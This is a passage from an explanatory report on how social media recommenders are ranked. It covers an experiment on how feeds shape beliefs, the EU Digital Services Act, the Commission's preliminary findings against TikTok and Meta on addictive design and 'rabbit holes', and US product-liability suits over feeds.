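| Ben's guide to fixing a tap | 0.27 | 0.3 | **0.53** | 0.36 |
| Cal's jibe | **0.55** | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Dee's hospital article | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.35 | **0.77** |

Each standard ranks a different post first, even though every prediction is accurate. Cal's post comes second on stated preference because this user dislikes the party Cal mocks and readily says so. Ana's photo does badly on bridging because strangers on both sides are indifferent to it. A single bridging score for everyone suits notes on misleading posts better than pictures of friends.

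The company could combine the four scores, but it would then have to choose how much each one counts. It could also use different standards for different kinds of posts, such as stated preference for friends' photos and bridging for politics. That seems more sensible than using one standard for everything, though someone would still have to decide which posts count as politics, including unclear cases such as an article about a hospital.

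### What different rankings do to beliefs

The best ranking may also depend on how it affects the people who read it. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) compared five rankings in an experiment with about 1,500 Americans. The 2026 version reports the same main conclusions.

About 500 people first voted on 72 short posts that argued for or against six claims. Three claims were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that would soon prove true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs, read three posts on each claim and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

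- at random
- by the total number of votes, up or down
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side (personalized engagement)
- by how evenly upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives (bridging)
- by upvotes from the other side together with "passes" from the reader's own side ("intelligence-based" ranking, meant to show people good arguments that their own side overlooks)

Readers of the personalized feed found its posts the most insightful, but they ended up with less consensus and less accurate beliefs than readers of any other feed. Their approval was therefore a poor guide to whether the posts had helped them, which is a problem for any standard that relies on satisfaction surveys.

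The alternatives had mixed results. The table gives the chance that a group of readers drawn from one feed improved more than a group drawn from another, so 50% means no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: more consensus on opinions | Intelligence-based: more accurate group predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Total votes | 38% | 17% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% |
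| The other alternative | 33% | 57% |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement but less than random posts. The intelligence-based feed did worse on accuracy than the feed ranked by total votes, even though readers rated the vote-ranked feed the least civil and most emotional. The researchers describe this as partial support for both alternatives. That is fair but generous, because their rule required an approach to beat only one of its four rivals.

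Bridging may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers measured it. They counted only the balance between the two sides, so a post with five upvotes from each would rank above one with 120 from liberals and 100 from conservatives. Community Notes requires a high level of approval as well as balance. The experiment also used only three claims of each type, and the results varied a lot between claims, so the averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of posts can change what people believe immediately afterwards, but weak evidence about which ranking is best.

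Burton and colleagues also question whether consensus is always a good aim. If a society is trying to predict how far the sea will rise, agreement on a wrong answer is worse than differing predictions whose average is right. Lorenz-Spreen argues in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) that even a better ranking would achieve little if people abandoned the platform.

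### From the ranking to the whole platform

A company could adopt any of these standards for its ranking and still run a badly aligned platform. Autoplay would still start the next video before the viewer decided to watch it. The company would still sell adverts, including fraudulent ones, through a separate auction. If it paid creators for replies, Cal would still have a reason to write jibes, even if bridging put them at the bottom of the feed.

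A standard for the whole platform needs outcome measures that are separate from the ranking signals. If a company ranks posts by predicted survey answers, better survey answers are weak evidence that users are better off. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues suggest borrowing the well-being measures that governments use, which combine how people say they feel, what they say they did and public statistics. A company could randomly assign groups of users to different feeds, interfaces or adverts for several months, then apply these measures to each group and follow up those who left.

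Measuring harm does little good if nobody can act on the results, as when limits on lost revenue restricted the Meta staff who vetted suspicious advertisers. Someone needs the authority to change the objective, the interface or the payments to creators when people are being harmed, even if this costs the company money. Burton and colleagues think regulation may be necessary because companies may resist rankings that threaten their business, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*. EU law already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not prescribe a ranking objective.

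A platform also affects people who don't use it. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues compare them to residents of a quiet street that a navigation app fills with traffic. The drivers may be delighted with the app, and a survey of its users would not reveal the problem. Among the American students asked about TikTok, non-users would on average have paid more than users to be rid of it.

One way to include non-users is a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that hears evidence and deliberates with trained facilitators. Ovadya and Thorburn describe such assemblies on abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. An assembly drawn from a country's whole population would automatically include non-users. But it would represent only that country, and someone would have to translate its conclusions into ranking weights.

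A volunteer food-delivery service has tried a more direct method. Its drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the service used the models' rankings as votes on how to assign deliveries. It counted the votes with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks in each vote. The researchers who ran the project reported that the new system distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer.

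Giving non-users a vote could change how the four posts rank. Suppose the company ranks them by engagement, the user by stated preference, a mediator between the parties by bridging, and the town's non-users by the public-interest norm. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. With all four votes, Ana's and Ben's posts get seven points each, and Cal's and Dee's get five each. Without the non-users' vote, Ana's gets six, Ben's and Cal's get five each, and Dee's article about the hospital comes last with two.

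## How the law makes platforms answer for their recommenders

EU lawmakers have not adopted any of these standards. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) instead makes companies responsible for identifying and reducing the harm their services might do.

The DSA applies to the whole service, so a ranking model can't comply with it or break it by itself. The same model might be acceptable in an app that pauses after half an hour until the user chooses to continue, but unacceptable in one that keeps playing videos at two in the morning.

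### What the Digital Services Act requires

The heaviest duties apply only to "very large" platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies Articles 27, 34, 35 and 38 as the ones that deal with recommenders.

| Article | Platforms | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Almost all | Explain the main ranking criteria in its terms, and make any choice of ranking easy to reach |
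| 34 | Very large | Assess the systemic risks of its service every year, including those from its recommender |
| 35 | Very large | Reduce those risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures |
| 38 | Very large | Offer at least one version of its recommender that does not use profiling |

Article 27 does not require companies to publish their weights. In the three-post example, raising X's reply weight from 5 to 20 moved Cal's jibe from last place to first. The statement "we give replies more weight than likes" would have been true before and after the change.

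Profiling, in Article 38, means using someone's personal data to predict things such as their interests. A chronological feed meets the requirement to offer an option without profiling, but the company can keep the profiled feed as the default, and few people change defaults. The app may also switch back those who do. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to make the option easy to find and to keep the user's choice. DSA Observatory's *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective* lists the case as an important early example of private enforcement.

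The systemic risks in Article 34 include threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health and people's well-being. Pałka and Ilczuk (2026), in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act*, find three separate protections for the mind in this list: individual well-being, mental health as part of public health, and the fundamental right to mental integrity. They argue that the EU can use the DSA against mental harms that stem from the advertising model without waiting years for a new law.

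Companies must also assess the risks of major new features before launching them. In 2024 TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It gave people points worth money for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, objected that TikTok had not submitted an assessment first, and TikTok withdrew the rewards.

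### TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the DSA. The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender together. It is a formal accusation, which TikTok can answer before the Commission decides.

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thinks TikTok's safeguards don't work well, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It wants TikTok to gradually disable infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

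A TikTok spokesperson told Tech Policy Press that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

### The "rabbit hole" finding

The Commission went further on 6 November and preliminarily found that the recommender behind TikTok's main page, the "For You" feed, breaks the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes an alleged feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

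Investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials cited "what I eat in a day" videos, which can seem harmless one at a time but, in their view, do damage when a vulnerable teenager sees hundreds of them. One official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model", meaning one built mainly on engagement. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials also called the investigation EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

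The Commission accuses TikTok of failing both to assess this risk properly and to reduce it. TikTok's "dispersion" technique is supposed to break up runs of similar videos, but the Commission considers it ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release, which Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes at length, the button is weak because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something.

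Suppose a recommender ranks videos by expected viewing time and subtracts 40 seconds multiplied by the chance that the user will press "not interested". A girl watches weight-loss videos for 24 seconds on average and other videos for 12. If she presses the button on one weight-loss video in five, their average score falls to 16, which is still higher than 12. She would have to reject more than 30% of them before other videos overtook them. (These numbers are invented, and TikTok's real formula is more complicated.)

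The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort how the platform works, and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control".

If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly aimed for $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

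### What TikTok measured

TikTok had identified much of this risk itself. In its 2025 risk assessment, it accepted that repeatedly watching what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how the company still reached a reassuring conclusion.

TikTok put repeated exposure in a broad category with other risks, including dangerous challenges, and rated the whole category "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them. Outsiders can't tell from these ratings how likely or how severe TikTok considers rabbit holes to be.

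The evidence for the lower rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules. If a user sees 300 dieting videos in a week and six break the rules, TikTok could remove all six and report perfect enforcement, but the user would still see the other 294. Isola also notes that the report does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and that it measures the success of user controls by how many people use them, not by whether they change the feed.

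These criticisms are strong because they don't depend on disputed psychology. TikTok could have counted how many similar videos people saw in a row, with and without dispersion, and reported the result.

### Other platforms and the pace of enforcement

Meta received a similar finding on 10 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) covers the same features as the February case against TikTok. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open then. Later in July, the Commission objected to TikTok's treatment of minors' accounts, partly because TikTok can recommend videos from 16- and 17-year-olds' public accounts to any other user.

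None of these findings is a final decision. In mid-November, TikTok still had to reply formally to the rabbit-hole accusation. The Commission fined X about 17 months after issuing preliminary findings against it. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and on its rabbit holes in April 2028, and appeals could add years.

Companies can end a case sooner by offering binding commitments, as TikTok did in December 2025 over the transparency of its adverts. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the real use of the findings against Meta and TikTok is to encourage such commitments. The Commission has made specific demands before any court has decided whether it may, and a company might accept some of them to avoid a long dispute.

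### Defective design in US courts

The United States has no comparable law, but people who think a feed harmed them have sued the company that runs it. Their lawyers argue that the app is a defective product. They say the company chose features that foster compulsive use, knew or should have known that these features would harm young people, and failed to warn them.

In one such case in California, a 20-year-old claimed that they had become addicted to social media and that this had damaged their mental health. TikTok settled, according to University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). In late March 2026, US courts issued two rulings against Meta and Alphabet, which owns YouTube. Leibniz-HBI's *Meta and Alphabet Are Liable for Addictive Design* (2026) calls the rulings significant. TikTok later settled in Alabama too, but EU officials told Martin that this settlement "does not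 go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

Platforms have two main defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating them as the publisher of what their users post. The First Amendment protects a company's own speech, which may include its choices about what to show.

Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's design rather than its users' posts. This worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving, and a federal appeals court let them sue because Snap had made the filter itself.

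A recommender is a harder case because it is the company's own software but delivers other people's videos. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. Another federal appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them.

That reasoning also creates a problem for plaintiffs, because the First Amendment may protect a company's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's feed as expressive when the company applies its own content standards, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are expressive too. A company that defends its ranking as editorial judgment therefore weakens its claim that it is passing on other people's posts. If it instead calls the ranking a neutral prediction of what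 users will watch, it has a weaker argument that the ranking is its own speech.

Claims about infinite scroll or autoplay seem to have the best chance under these rules, because those features work the same way whatever the videos contain. A US version of the EU's rabbit-hole case would be harder to win, because the harm it alleges depends on the videos being about topics like sadness and dieting.

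### Whether anyone can prove the harm

A regulator and a court can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose 4% of teenagers would develop an eating disorder without a certain feature and 6% would with it. Among a million teenagers who have the feature, it causes 20,000 extra cases, which a regulator could reasonably call a systemic risk. But those are only a third of the 60,000 cases in the group, so a plaintiff who has to show that the feature probably caused their own illness needs other evidence too, such as records of what they watched and when they became ill.

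The DSA also makes the Commission's task easier because Article 34 requires companies to look for foreseeable harm. The Commission can show that TikTok neglected this duty, such as by not examining night-time use by minors, without showing that TikTok made anybody ill.

Ordering a redesign is harder to justify. The loop causes harm only if it shows people more of what they linger on and this makes them worse off. The Commission has good means of testing the first condition. It obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. Dittmer (2026), a researcher at the human rights group Amnesty International, explains in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the group also found that an account posing as a child could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive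 ones in less than an hour. Test accounts can exaggerate what real users see, but the Commission could check the pattern against TikTok's own records.

The evidence that such videos make people ill is weaker. Pałka and Ilczuk review research linking heavy social media use to depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but most of it is correlational, and people may use social media more because they are already depressed. In some experiments people felt better after cutting back, but those experiments changed how much they used a platform, not how often they saw videos on one theme. Expert judgment about which posts are harmful can't fully make up for the missing evidence, because hiding toxic posts for six weeks seemed to make users more anxious.

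TikTok may already have better evidence. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company made changes meant to keep users from repeatedly seeing harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show that the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok assigned people to the control group at random, comparing them with other users could show whether the changes reduced repetition and perhaps harm.

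The law's wording could also cause trouble for the Commission. Article 34 refers to "serious negative consequences" for well-being, and the DSA's preamble mentions designs that may cause or stimulate addictive behaviour. Pałka and Ilczuk cite an estimate that about 7% of adolescents in 29 countries meet clinical criteria for problematic use, while 57% of British girls say they think they are addicted. If a court took "serious" to mean something close to a clinical disorder, most of the girls' complaints might not count.

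### Whether assessing risks changes the objective

A company can write a thorough risk assessment and go on ranking by engagement. Article 35 of the DSA mentions changes to recommenders as one possible remedy, but the company chooses its measures first and the regulator has to show that they aren't good enough. Dittmer considers this the law's great weakness and wants binding design standards that companies have to prove they meet.

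TikTok quickly dropped the rewards in TikTok Lite, but it could do so without affecting its main business. Viewing time is much closer to what the company sells. Even if TikTok stopped ranking videos by it, the ranking could still favour videos that people are likely to finish, replay or share, and whether people finish a video is itself a measure of viewing time. The Commission would therefore have to check the resulting feed as well as the list of signals.

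The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, has the same problem. It would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Under a literal reading, a ranking that gave 99% of the weight to engagement and 1% to a survey would comply.

Morgan objects in the Verfassungsblog article that companies can't know in advance what the law demands. The DSA does not mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation, and the legal principle that penalties must rest on clear rules applies to the Commission too. Article 35(3) allows the Commission to issue guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation, but by July 2026 it had issued none on addictive design. Morgan expects this omission to count heavily against the Commission in court.

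That objection is persuasive about turning off autoplay by default, because nobody could have found that requirement in the text. It is less persuasive about the risk assessment, because TikTok could have realised without guidelines that removing rule-breaking videos does not show how repetitive the remaining ones are.

### What critics fear for speech

US politicians have attacked the DSA as censorship. Vice-President JD Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, and Congress has since spoken of a "Foreign Censorship Threat", according to an article by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. EU officials stress that the rabbit-hole case does not require TikTok to remove anything.

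However, a platform can limit speech without removing any videos. If a company faces an $11 billion fine and doesn't know how many sad videos are too many, it has a reason to show everyone fewer of them. Software that looks for videos about food and body image may not distinguish a teenager promoting starvation from one describing recovery. Both would then lose their audience, possibly without knowing why.

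In *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, Rachel Griffin of Sciences Po Law School (2025) describes the values that platforms must protect as vaguely defined and contestable. These values include "civic discourse" as well as health. If the Commission can press TikTok to recommend fewer videos about dieting, it could use the same articles to press for fewer about immigration, and the company might agree in private to avoid a fine.

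The danger depends a lot on the remedy. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, the change would apply to every video, whatever its subject or opinion. Dispersion, however, requires somebody to list the subjects that people should see less often, and at present TikTok makes that list itself. The DSA offers some protection because Article 34 requires companies to consider freedom of expression, among other rights. A platform that buries lawful posts to please the regulator therefore creates a risk that it must also assess. But the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which makes it hard for creators to find out whether regulators' tests led a platform to bury their videos.
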